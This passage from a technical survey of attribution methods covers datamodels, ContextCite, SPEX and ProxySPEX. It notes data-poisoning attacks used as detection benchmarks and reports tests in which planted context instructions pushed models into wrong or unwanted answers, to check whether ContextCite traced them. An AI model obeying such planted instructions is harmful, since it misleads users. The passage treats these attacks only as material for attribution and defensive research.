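|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures with correct labels | 4,960 | 10 | From scratch | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 poisoned | 50,000 | 50 | From scratch | 12,490 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned | 49,970 | 20 | From scratch | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| EMNIST | 3,578 | 10 | From scratch | 1,890 | 100% | 78.9% |
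| CIFAR-10, 50 poisoned | 50,000 | 50 | Warm start | 18,730 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned | 49,970 | 20 | Warm start | 14,980 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet | 5,025 | 5 | Warm start | 739 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 11 | Warm start | 2,630 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

These counts are far below the 300,000 networks trained for the CIFAR-10 datamodels, but Lin and colleagues only needed to identify a few units with strong effects. They also knew k when they chose the number of runs, but a user investigating a real attack would not know it.

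The constant c ranges from 8 to 48, partly, it seems, because of noise. A warm start means briefly fine-tuning the finished model on each subset instead of training a new one. On CIFAR-10, this cut the time per run from 108.5 seconds to 7.9, but the outputs were noisier because the model had already learned from the excluded examples. With 20 poisoned pictures and c = 8, recall was 58.8% for training from scratch and 0.8% for warm starts. Warm starts needed six times as many runs to reach 64.8% recall, though they would still take less than half the total time.

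Lin and colleagues also compared LASSO, without knockoffs, with a plain difference of means. They set the cut-off for the difference of means so that both methods had the same recall. On the Amazon reviews, LASSO had a precision of 97.9%, compared with 5.6% for the difference of means. With 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures and training from scratch, the precisions were 88.3% and 28.5%. LASSO was more precise in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the attack with correct labels, where LASSO had a precision of 84.0% and the difference of means 100%.

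### When influence is spread over many examples

An ordinary prediction may depend on many training examples, unlike a poisoning attack, which is designed to work through a few. *Data Valuation by Fusing Global and Local Statistical Information* (2024) points out that using LASSO amounts to assuming in advance that the weights follow a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero. If that assumption is wrong, LASSO discards every real effect below the threshold that Saunshi and colleagues derived, even with unlimited runs.

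Training examples might contribute a total of 1 to the margin of each of two test pictures. For one picture, ten examples contribute 0.1 each. For the other, 10,000 examples contribute 0.0001 each. With a threshold of 0.01, LASSO gives each of the ten examples a weight of 0.09 and each of the 10,000 a weight of zero. It would predict no change from removing all 10,000, although the margin would drop by 1. Lowering the threshold enough to fix this is impractical, because detecting an effect of 0.0001 with σ = 1 and z = 3 takes 3.6 billion runs.

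The error would barely lower the usual scores, the LDS and R², because both use random subsets. Between random halves of the training set, the 10,000 small effects together change the margin by a standard deviation of only 0.005, compared with 0.16 for the ten large ones. Removing zero-weight pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues did, would not reveal the error either, because they picked the pictures at random. If 10,000 of the 50,000 training pictures each had an effect of 0.0001, removing a random 2,560 would lower the margin by only about 0.05.

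For weights that are only approximately sparse, Lin and colleagues' guarantee has an error floor proportional to

(sum of the absolute weights outside the largest k) / √k

They suspect this explains a result on a poisoned set of handwritten digits. Their Shapley estimates were the most accurate with few runs, but Kernel SHAP was slightly better with more than 50 runs per example.

Grouping examples into larger units can recover influence that is spread out, as long as the influential examples are concentrated in certain groups. The EMNIST attack involved 6,600 poisoned characters among 252,015. The formula gave 1,890 runs with writers as units, but would give about 1.9 million with single characters as units and the same c. But if the 10,000 small effects were scattered across groups at random, each group would contain a similar share of them and no group would stand out.

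Evidence from image classifiers supports both sparse and diffuse influence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images that depended strongly on at least one training image, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one, which is the sparsest influence possible. But the 1,462 make up 2.9% of the test set, and the search was designed to find strong individual effects. The other 97% could depend on many images or on none in particular.

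For large language models, the evidence comes from gradient-based estimates, because nobody can retrain the models often enough to check. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) examined a model with 22 billion parameters. The most influential 1% of the training sequences it scanned accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Influence was therefore heavily concentrated, but still not sparse enough for LASSO. In a scan of five million sequences, 1% is 50,000 sequences, and by the threshold formula, identifying them would take about 1.5 million pretraining runs, even if their effects were strong. For most queries, those sequences would probably still leave out at least half of the positive influence.

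The type of question may matter too. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, in a 35-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked documents held a larger share of the positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. According to the paper, this share is a doubtful measure because negative influence may cancel much of the positive total. In absolute terms, the top documents had less influence on the reasoning questions.

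*Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on small GPT-2 models, using phenomena chosen because they seemed likely to depend on specific training examples. Interactions between examples still played a considerable role. The study used a single training seed, so it cannot separate influence from chance as well as repeated runs could. If the finding holds, some of what these models learn cannot be attributed to any individual example, and a longer list of per-example weights would not capture it.

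## ContextCite: attributing a language model's answer to its context

Language models often answer questions using text supplied with the prompt, such as a web page or a set of search results. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) traces an answer back to the sentences of that text.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

ContextCite identifies the sentences in the context that caused the model to generate a statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution. They distinguish it from corroborative attribution, which most citation systems perform and which looks for sentences that imply the statement.

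The main example in ContextCite shows how its results can differ from those of a corroborative method. Llama-3-8B received an article on the climate of Antarctica and a question about what the weather is like there in January. It answered that January temperatures at McMurdo Station range from −26 °C to −3 °C. In the article, −26 °C is the mean for August and −3 °C is the mean for January. No sentence supports the answer, so a corroborative method might return nothing. ContextCite gives a large weight to the sentence that the model misread, and a user who looked there would find the mistake.

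A sentence can also support a statement without causing the model to make it. In another example, Llama-3-8B stated that the politician Sir Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia, and no sentence of the article about him scored above 0.04. The model may have learned the fact in training, or so many sentences may have hinted at it that no single one mattered, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

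The citations a model writes may have little to do with what caused its answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter model chose its citations by shallow heuristics, in a process that ran in parallel with the one that produced the answer.

### The algorithm

ContextCite takes the context, the question and the answer that the model has already given, and proceeds as follows:

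1. Split the context into d sentences.
2. Toss a fair coin for each sentence, delete the ones that lose and join up the rest.
3. Run the model once on the shortened context, the question and the original answer, and record the probability p of the statement.
4. Convert p to log-odds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of m masks, then fit LASSO. The weights are the attributions.

ContextCite computes the probability of the existing answer rather than generating a new one. The probability of a statement is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words or word fragments that the model generates one at a time), each given everything before it. A single forward pass produces these probabilities for the whole answer, so the same m passes can be used to attribute every sentence in it. Only the regression has to be repeated for each sentence.

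Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same LASSO penalty for every example, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tuned it for each picture. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly LIME with equal weights for all samples. The surrogate therefore approximates the model's behaviour when about half the sentences are missing, which may differ from its behaviour when the context is nearly complete. They also tried Kernel SHAP's weights, but equal weights picked out sentences whose removal had a larger effect, especially with few evaluations.

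ContextCite estimates that 32 evaluations take 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. This is probably an overestimate for long contexts, since the shortened contexts contain only half the sentences on average. The evaluations are independent, so they can all run in parallel.

### Why 32 evaluations were enough for 98 sentences

The Antarctica article has 98 sentences, and two of them dominated the fit to 32 evaluations. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' figure, a sentence about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula has a weight of 58.1 and the McMurdo sentence has 33.9. The next largest positive weight shown is 3.06, for a sentence about precipitation. The actual log-odds form four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences are present. Removing both lowers the log-odds by about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

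A drop of 33.9 in log-odds divides the odds by about 5 × 10¹⁴. Long answers can produce drops this large because the changes accumulate over tokens. If 50 tokens each become half as likely, the log-probability falls by about 35. For the same reason, scores for long and short statements are not comparable.

ContextCite needs far fewer evaluations than the 300,000 used for the CIFAR-10 datamodels, mainly because the effects it measures are larger. If the weights shown account for nearly all the variation, the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 34 over random masks. By the formula in the previous section, a difference of means would then need 12 evaluations to put the estimated effect of the Peninsula sentence three standard errors from zero, and 36 for the McMurdo sentence. A training picture with an effect of one hundredth of a standard deviation would need 360,000.

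Regression gets more information from the same 32 evaluations than a difference of means does. In a difference of means, the McMurdo sentence's estimated effect would be 2.8 standard errors from zero, while the largest chance deviation among the 96 minor sentences would be about 3. Once the regression accounts for the Peninsula sentence, the McMurdo estimate is 5.6 standard errors from zero and easy to pick out.

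The score is also deterministic, whereas training noise accounts for about 77% of the variance in a typical CIFAR-10 image's margin. Any prediction error from a well-estimated linear surrogate here is therefore due to interactions.

The number of evaluations LASSO needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so having 98 units instead of 50,000 reduces it by a factor of 2.4. For least squares, the factor would be about 500.

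### How many sentences an answer depends on

As evidence for sparsity, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. They tested Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail, where the model summarises news articles, and Natural Questions, where it answers search queries using Wikipedia articles. The 95th percentile of the count was 11 sentences for the summaries and 6 for the answers, although the Wikipedia articles averaged 103 sentences.

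LASSO's threshold of 2k ln(N − k) indicates roughly how many evaluations these counts require. For an article of 103 sentences, 32 evaluations are enough if the statement depends on at most three sentences, but about 55 are needed if it depends on six. A news summary that depends on 11 of 32 sentences would need about 67, twice the minimum for least squares, so sparsity doesn't reduce the number of evaluations there. This is consistent with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that 64, 128 or 256 evaluations can improve the attributions further.

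The counts may also be too low, because they leave out redundant sentences, for which the regression still has to estimate weights.

LASSO predicted the log-odds on held-out masks more accurately than least squares when there were few evaluations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with 32 to 512 evaluations, and the average errors were roughly 6 to 16 for the news summaries and 2 to 5 for Natural Questions. An error of 6 in the log-odds changes the odds by a factor of about 400. The surrogate is useful because the effects it estimates are larger than these errors. For one news summary, the top four sentences scored 34.3, 19.1, 18.4 and 10.8.

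### Tests on question answering and summaries

The main evaluation used Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about whole Wikipedia articles, which average 166 sentences. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from several short documents, which together average 42 sentences. CNN DailyMail has news articles that average 32 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only examples that fit within Llama-3-8B's limit of 8,192 tokens.

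The ContextCite paper scores each method by LDS and by the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5. The top-k drop is the fall in the statement's log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring sentences. The paper compares ContextCite with removing each sentence in turn (leave-one-out), averaging the model's attention weights, measuring gradients, and comparing the meaning of each sentence with that of the statement.

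ContextCite with 32 evaluations matched or beat all of these. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out at k = 1, because it tests the removal of each sentence on its own, but it takes about five times as many forward passes as ContextCite on an average TyDi QA article. It can do worse at k = 3 or 5, because it may miss sentences that matter only when others are also removed.

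ContextCite again outperformed the alternatives on HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, which used 32 evaluations and included fewer alternatives. It still matched or beat the alternatives on the reading-comprehension dataset DROP when the units were single words, but its LDS was lower than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement depends on many individual words, or because words depend on one another too strongly for a linear surrogate to capture.

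To test ContextCite on cases where the cause was known in advance, the researchers planted instructions in the context that made the model give a wrong or unwanted response, then checked whether ContextCite ranked those instructions first. It did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones on Phi-3-mini, and in 90 of 91 attacks of another optimised kind on Llama-3-8B. Their overall figure of more than 95% therefore mostly reflects the Llama-3-8B attacks.

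One apparent failure was arguably a success. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire, rather than to the planted text. The model refused even without the planted text.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

These results are for small models from 2024, and later studies have repeated some of them on newer models. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four methods on the same three datasets. The table gives ContextCite's LDS, with the runner-up's in brackets. The runner-up was always AttriBoT, a faster approximation to leave-one-out.

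| Model | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.97 (0.88) | 0.87 (0.76) | 0.94 (0.85) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 (0.94) | 0.87 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.87) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 (0.88) | 0.77 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.84) |

ContextCite's scores are high on all three models but lower on the largest. A larger model may be able to produce more of the answers without the context, so the context would have smaller effects to detect. However, one pair of Qwen models is too little evidence to establish a trend.

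Trinh and colleagues point out that LDS favours ContextCite because it tests predictions for random removals, which is what ContextCite fits. The top-1 drop ranks the methods differently. On Qwen3-8B, removing AttriBoT's top-ranked source lowered the log-probability by 92 to 105 across the three datasets, compared with 45 to 62 for ContextCite's. On Qwen3-32B, the two methods' drops were nearly equal for both question-answering datasets. On Llama-3-8B with TyDi QA, the drop was 64 for ContextCite and 39 for AttriBoT. Exact leave-one-out picks the source whose removal causes the largest drop, so ContextCite could not have beaten it on the same answers, and AttriBoT's approximation was probably poor there.

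Other comparisons are less favourable to ContextCite. *TracLLM* (2025), which proposes a rival method for long contexts, calls ContextCite's performance on them "sub-optimal". In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used 32 to 256 evaluations to fit the same kind of surrogate as ContextCite on newer small models, including one that writes out its reasoning before answering. A learned combination of attention weights did about as well with less computation than one forward pass.

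### Knowledge the model already has

Trinh and colleagues also tested what happens to the scores when a model learns the content of its context. They fine-tuned models on cybersecurity texts, which raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 42.2% to 76.6% when it was given no context. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models six passages per question, three from the training texts and three from texts the models had not been trained on.

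ContextCite ranked the passages differently before and after fine-tuning, with agreement between the two rankings of 0.39 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Its scores were also no better than chance at identifying which passages the model had trained on. Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful, but this depends on how faithfulness is defined. A model that has learned a fact may rely less on the passage that states it, in which case the passage's contributive score should fall. The result is a problem mainly for users who take a low score to mean that a passage is irrelevant.

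### Where the method fails

Repeated information is a more basic problem, as with near-duplicate training pictures. If five sentences state the same fact and any one is enough, the surrogate assigns each 1/16 of the total effect. It then predicts that removing all five has only 5/16 of the true effect, and a user may conclude that the fact hardly mattered.

The cybersecurity passages probably overlapped in this way. On the original Qwen3-32B, ContextCite's top three passages alone recovered 78% of the accuracy that the full context added, but removing them lost only 19%. Overlap is not the whole explanation, since the three passages that TracLLM selected recovered all of the added accuracy, and removing them lost 44%.

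Reasoning over several sentences causes the opposite error. If an answer requires three sentences together, removing any one of them from the full context has the full effect. The surrogate gives each sentence only a quarter of that effect, because the other two are both present in only a quarter of random masks. HotpotQA, which requires this kind of reasoning, has the lowest LDS for every model in the table. Surrogates with interaction terms can represent both patterns, but they have more weights to estimate.

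Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. Earlier parts of the answer can also hide the influence of a context sentence. If the model has already written that someone was born in 1990, it can work out that he is 34 without the context, so the sentence that gave his birth year may get no credit for his age.

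Evaluations held out of the fit can expose a poor surrogate, but ContextCite comes with no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove one for a different algorithm, which estimates every leave-one-out effect. They assume that the output is stable, meaning roughly that the higher-order terms shrink quickly when one expands the output in powers of how strongly each token is suppressed. The number of evaluations needed for an error of about ε is then of order

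√(log(1/ε)) / ε

regardless of the length of the context. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee does not help when information is repeated, because each of the five sentences has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The algorithm also needs derivatives from inside the model, and Liaw and colleagues tested it only on a model with one billion parameters.

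ContextCite needs less access, but it still needs the probability of a fixed answer, which a service that returns only text does not provide. Generating many new answers and counting how often the original recurs would not work, because after a removal that divides the odds by 5 × 10¹⁴, the original answer would practically never appear. The user would have to score the answer with another model, which may rely on different sentences.

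## SPEX and ProxySPEX: the cost of adding interactions

A linear surrogate gives each word a single weight, so it cannot describe a word whose effect depends on which other words are present. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A classifier scores the sentence as positive, but masking "never" makes the score negative. LIME and SHAP give both "never" and "fails" positive weights, so a reader might conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as praise.

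Some made-up scores show how much a linear fit can miss here:

| "never" | "fails" | Score | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 2 | 0.75 |
| Kept | Removed | −1 | 0.25 |
| Removed | Kept | −1 | 0.25 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 | −0.25 |

Each word gets a weight of 0.5, and the R² is only 0.07. In the Fourier expansion, where z is 1 for a kept word and −1 for a removed one, the score is

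f = 0.25 + 0.25z₁ + 0.25z₂ + 1.25z₁z₂

and the last term accounts for the other 93% of the variance.

### Why not list every combination

The obvious way to include interactions is to add a column to the regression for every combination of up to d units. With n units, the number of columns grows roughly as nᵈ. For 100 units, there are 4,950 pairs, which LASSO can easily handle, but about 79 million combinations of up to five units.

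The number of evaluations grows much more slowly than the number of columns. If 100 of the 79 million combinations matter and noise is low, LASSO's threshold of 2k ln(N − k) gives about 3,600 evaluations. But the regression table would have nearly 300 billion entries, about 19 times as many as the one Ilyas and colleagues needed for CIFAR-10, and it would explain only one prompt. The main obstacle is therefore searching through the combinations.

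### How SPEX finds interactions without listing them

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) avoids the search by choosing masks whose outputs reveal which combinations matter. It relies on sparsity among the Fourier coefficients.

SPEX begins by giving each unit a random code of b = 8 zeros and ones. Each of the 256 possible patterns of eight zeros and ones then defines a mask, which keeps a unit if its code and the pattern both have a one in an odd number of positions. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs produces 256 sums, each over a different group of coefficients. Kang and colleagues call this aliasing. With 100 units, each sum contains 2⁹² coefficients, but nearly all of them are close to zero.

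If 100 large coefficients fall into the 256 sums at random, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum. SPEX repeats the procedure with C = 3 independent sets of codes, which raises each one's chance of being alone in at least one sum to about 97%.

SPEX next works out which combination a large coefficient belongs to. It takes the same 256 masks, switches a chosen group of units between kept and removed, and runs the model again. This switch, called a shift, changes the sign of a coefficient if its combination contains an odd number of the switched units. For the pair "never" and "fails", switching "never" alone changes the sign, but switching "acting" alone does not. Shifting every unit separately would identify the combination, but 100 units would require 100 shifts.

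SPEX reduces this number by using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, to choose which units to switch together. About t log₂ n shifts can then identify any combination of up to t units. Kang and colleagues set t = 5, which gives 40 shifts for 100 units.

The smaller coefficients in a sum can make some of the signs wrong. The basic version of the decoder works if the number of wrong signs plus the number of units in the combination is at most t. With t = 5, it can recover a pair despite up to three wrong signs, but it can recover a combination of five units only if all 40 signs are right. Kang and colleagues also use a version that gives less weight to less certain signs.

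When SPEX identifies a combination, it estimates its coefficient and subtracts it from the sums in all three sets. A sum that had two large coefficients may then have only one, which SPEX can identify. SPEX repeats this process, called message passing, until it finds no new combinations.

The number of evaluations is approximately

C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n = 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64 ≈ 25,500

for 100 units. The number that Kang and colleagues list is 31,488, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and each set also needs one unshifted run. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, quote about 20,000 for the same number of units, which is closer to what the formula gives with a natural logarithm (17,700).

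By any of these counts, SPEX uses several times as many evaluations as the 3,600 suggested for LASSO, but it doesn't have to build the enormous table. It also scales well, since going from 100 to 1,000 units adds only 37% to the number of evaluations. SPEX chooses all its masks in advance, so the evaluations can run in parallel.

SPEX can fail if the coefficients are not sparse, but two studies support the assumption that they are. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions on 20 inputs and found that most were close to zero across several language models and datasets. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions could closely reproduce a model's output on every possible mask. Testing every mask is feasible only for short inputs. With 10 units, 3% is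 about 31 interactions, but with 100 units it would be about 4 × 10²⁸, so this result does not establish the much greater sparsity that SPEX needs.

### How much variance linear fits miss

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with linear methods on three datasets. DistilBERT, a small text classifier, scored the film reviews in Sentiment, and a Llama model with three billion parameters answered the questions in DROP and HotpotQA. The masked units were words in Sentiment and DROP and sentences in HotpotQA. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input. The LASSO column shows the results for LIME.

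| Dataset | Units | LASSO | Kernel SHAP | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 64–127 | 0.66 | −1.17 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 | 0.62 | −6.77 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | −17.31 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 128–255 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.46 | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.87 |
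| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | −0.31 | 0.63 |

The linear fits missed 17% to 41% of the variance for film reviews, 47% to 62% for HotpotQA and 54% to 71% for DROP. Nearly all of this is approximation error, because the fits used 16,000 to 43,000 evaluations, far more than a linear surrogate needs, and the outputs have no training noise. The losses were largest on the two question-answering tasks, HotpotQA and DROP, where the model has to combine facts or do arithmetic with numbers from different parts of the text.

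The linear fits look worse here than ContextCite's did on HotpotQA. ContextCite reached an LDS of 0.87 with Llama-3-8B, which corresponds very roughly to an R² of 0.76. The difference might arise because Kang and colleagues used a smaller model, asked it for the shortest possible answers and replaced sentences with a placeholder instead of deleting them. The share of variance that a linear fit misses can therefore vary for the same dataset.

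Kernel SHAP often has a negative R², which means it predicts worse than the average output would. Its Shapley values can still be correct, because its surrogate has to match the model on the full and empty inputs but can be far off when half the units are missing. For the ten near-duplicate training pictures in the section on datamodels, the exact Shapley values of 0.1 predict an average output of 0.5 on random halves, but the true average is 0.999. The output hardly varies, so this error gives an R² of about −280. LASSO is a better choice for predicting the effect of random removals from a long input.

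SPEX is not always more accurate than a regression that lists the interactions explicitly. For HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, a regression with a term for every pair of sentences had an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX. Kang and colleagues suggest that a more refined version of SPEX would switch to such a regression when the input is short enough.

Interactions can also be easier to interpret than separate weights. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences of context, the largest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In another test, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is already heading away from the people on the track. SHAP's most negative weights were on the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction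 that combined them with "pulling" and "lever". This interaction suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

### ProxySPEX: learning interactions with trees

Tens of thousands of evaluations per prompt take too much compute for most large models. Butler and colleagues reduce this number with a second assumption, that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a combination has a large coefficient, some of its smaller subsets usually do too.

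They measure this with the direct subset rate. For the k largest coefficients, it is

DSR = (1/k) Σ_S (share of the sets made by dropping one unit from S that are also among the k largest)

where the sum runs over the k combinations. Suppose the four largest coefficients are the constant, unit 1, unit 2 and the pair of units 1 and 3. The constant counts as 1 by definition. Units 1 and 2 each score 1, because dropping the only unit leaves the constant, which is on the list. The pair scores ½, because unit 1 is on the list but unit 3 is not. The direct subset rate is therefore 7/8.

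Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples from film reviews and image captions until R² exceeded 0.9, and the rate was consistently above 80%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because single units automatically score 1 whenever the constant is on the list. If 60 of the 100 largest coefficients are the constant and single units, the rate cannot fall below 60%. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as k grew but still supported the hierarchy. The test used DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with text. Neither model generates text, so the evidence for chatbots is less direct.

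ProxySPEX exploits the hierarchy by fitting gradient-boosted trees to the masks and outputs. A decision tree predicts the output by splitting on whether one unit at a time is masked, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can represent an interaction by splitting on "fails" only after it has split on "never". The fitting algorithm chooses each split greedily, according to how much that split alone improves the prediction. This works well when the units in an interaction also have separate effects, because the algorithm can find one of them first and then the other.

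The interactions can be read off the finished trees exactly, without more evaluations. At each question, let A be the expansion for the branch where the unit is present and B the expansion for the branch where it is absent. The expansion for the whole tree from that point is

(A + B)/2 + z · (A − B)/2

For the scores in the first table, a tree that splits on "never" and then "fails" has A = 0.5 + 1.5z₂ and B = −z₂. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.25z₁ + 0.25z₂ + 1.25z₁z₂, the same expansion as before. ProxySPEX adds the expansions of all the trees and keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit. It can then re-estimate these coefficients by regression if cross-validation shows an improvement.

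The greedy choice is also the method's weakness. If the two words had no separate effects, neither question would improve the prediction on its own, so there would be no basis for choosing either one first. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated output that depended on ten random combinations of five units but not on any of their subsets. Boosted trees performed poorly on it, although they clearly outperformed LASSO, random forests and neural networks on a hierarchical output.

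### ProxySPEX against LASSO and SPEX

Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n evaluations for an input with n units. They reason that the number of important interactions may grow in proportion to n, while the number of evaluations per interaction grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They call this a heuristic, and no theorem guarantees that the budget is enough.

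| Dataset | Model | Inputs | Units per input | Evaluations per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DistilBERT | 20 | 256–512 words | 4,096–36,864 |
| DROP | Llama | 50 | 256–512 words | 4,096–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 50 | 64–128 sentences | 768–7,168 |
| MS-COCO | CLIP | 50 | 60–85 image patches and caption words | 709–4,358 |

(The main text of the ProxySPEX paper gives the Llama models eight billion parameters, but its appendix gives them three billion.)

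On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX had a higher R² than LASSO at every budget, by about 15% to 25% on average. LASSO soon stopped improving as the budget grew, a sign of approximation error, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. Removing the units ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those LASSO selected.

ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the evaluations. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because it takes longer to fit. The speedup should be larger for models that take longer to run.

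With these budgets, SPEX often did worse than LASSO and was competitive only near the top of the range. The aliasing step explains why. For 100 units, a budget of 8n log₂ n is about 5,300 evaluations, enough for five-digit codes but not eight-digit ones, so SPEX has only 32 sums for each set of codes. If 100 coefficients are equally large, each has only a 4% chance of being alone in its sum, and SPEX can identify very few of them. LASSO can still estimate the single-unit effects. Kang and colleagues had reported that SPEX often beat linear fits even with four-digit codes, so when it falls behind probably depends on how much a few coefficients dominate.

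None of these experiments used a budget as small as ContextCite's. For an article with 98 sentences, even 2n log₂ n is about 1,300 evaluations, 40 times the 32 that ContextCite used. A user who can run only 32 evaluations will probably have to accept a linear fit.

### Attention heads

The units can also be parts of the model. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They studied three groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, each with three layers and 96 heads in total. For each group, they measured the model's accuracy on 120 questions about American history with each of 5,000 random subsets of heads switched off. At 1.7 seconds per subset, each group took about 2.5 hours on one H100 processor.

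They then used the fitted surrogates to decide which heads to keep. Models pruned with ProxySPEX answered more of the remaining 111 questions correctly than models pruned with LASSO at every pruning level they tested. With so few questions, chance can easily shift accuracy by several percentage points. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

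A linear fit may still be enough for finding the few most important heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used LASSO to find the heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. They switched off the top five heads that each method found and measured the drop in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on simple arithmetic:

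| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 points | 61.2 points |
| LASSO | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 points | 61.2 points |
| LASSO | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 points | 46.1 points |

Bair and colleagues conclude that interactions are unnecessary for this purpose. Their comparison gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of the evaluations that Butler and colleagues had used, but it also restricted the search to three layers that contain the two most important heads. Those two heads account for a drop of 35 points, so almost any sparse method should do well if it finds them. Interactions may matter more for predicting accuracy after removing many heads, which depends on how the less important heads combine.

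### Pairs of training pictures

For attribution to training data, Butler and colleagues reused the 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks Ilyas and colleagues had trained, each on a random half of the data. The number of networks is 0.38 times n log₂ n, where n is the 50,000 training images, well below the range in their other experiments. They fitted ProxySPEX for 60 test images, six from each class.

They looked for redundant and synergistic interactions. Redundant pictures have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and the examples they found were mostly near-duplicates. Synergistic pictures have more effect together than that sum, for example when pictures from different classes help to define the boundary between those classes. The rule for telling the two kinds apart is imperfect. For one test picture of a frog, it labelled a redundant pair of bird pictures as synergistic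 because those pictures also took part in larger interactions.

The study does not report whether ProxySPEX predicted the margins of new networks better than a linear datamodel. The pairs it displays are plausible, but they are the strongest from each fit, so they give little indication of how much of the variance interactions explain.

Pairs are much harder to detect than single pictures when training is noisy. The interaction between two pictures is calculated from four averages, one for each way of including or leaving them out, and each average comes from a quarter of the runs. Its standard error is 4σ/√m, twice that of a single picture's effect. There are also 1.25 billion possible pairs, which roughly doubles the logarithm in the formula for the number of runs. Finding a pair therefore takes about eight times as many runs as finding a single picture with an effect of the same size.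 With 300,000 runs, an interaction has to be about 0.05σ to be distinguishable from chance in a search of all pairs. ProxySPEX narrows the search mainly to pairs that include a picture with a visible effect of its own, but it cannot reduce the noise in each estimate.

### The proxy's interactions and the model's

ProxySPEX reports the interactions in its trees, which may differ from those in the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* and propose a method, ProxySHAP, to correct the bias. ProxySHAP also fits boosted trees, but it then estimates the interactions in the residuals, the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. Adding these interactions to those from the trees removes the bias. This correction needs no new model evaluations because it reuses the same masks.

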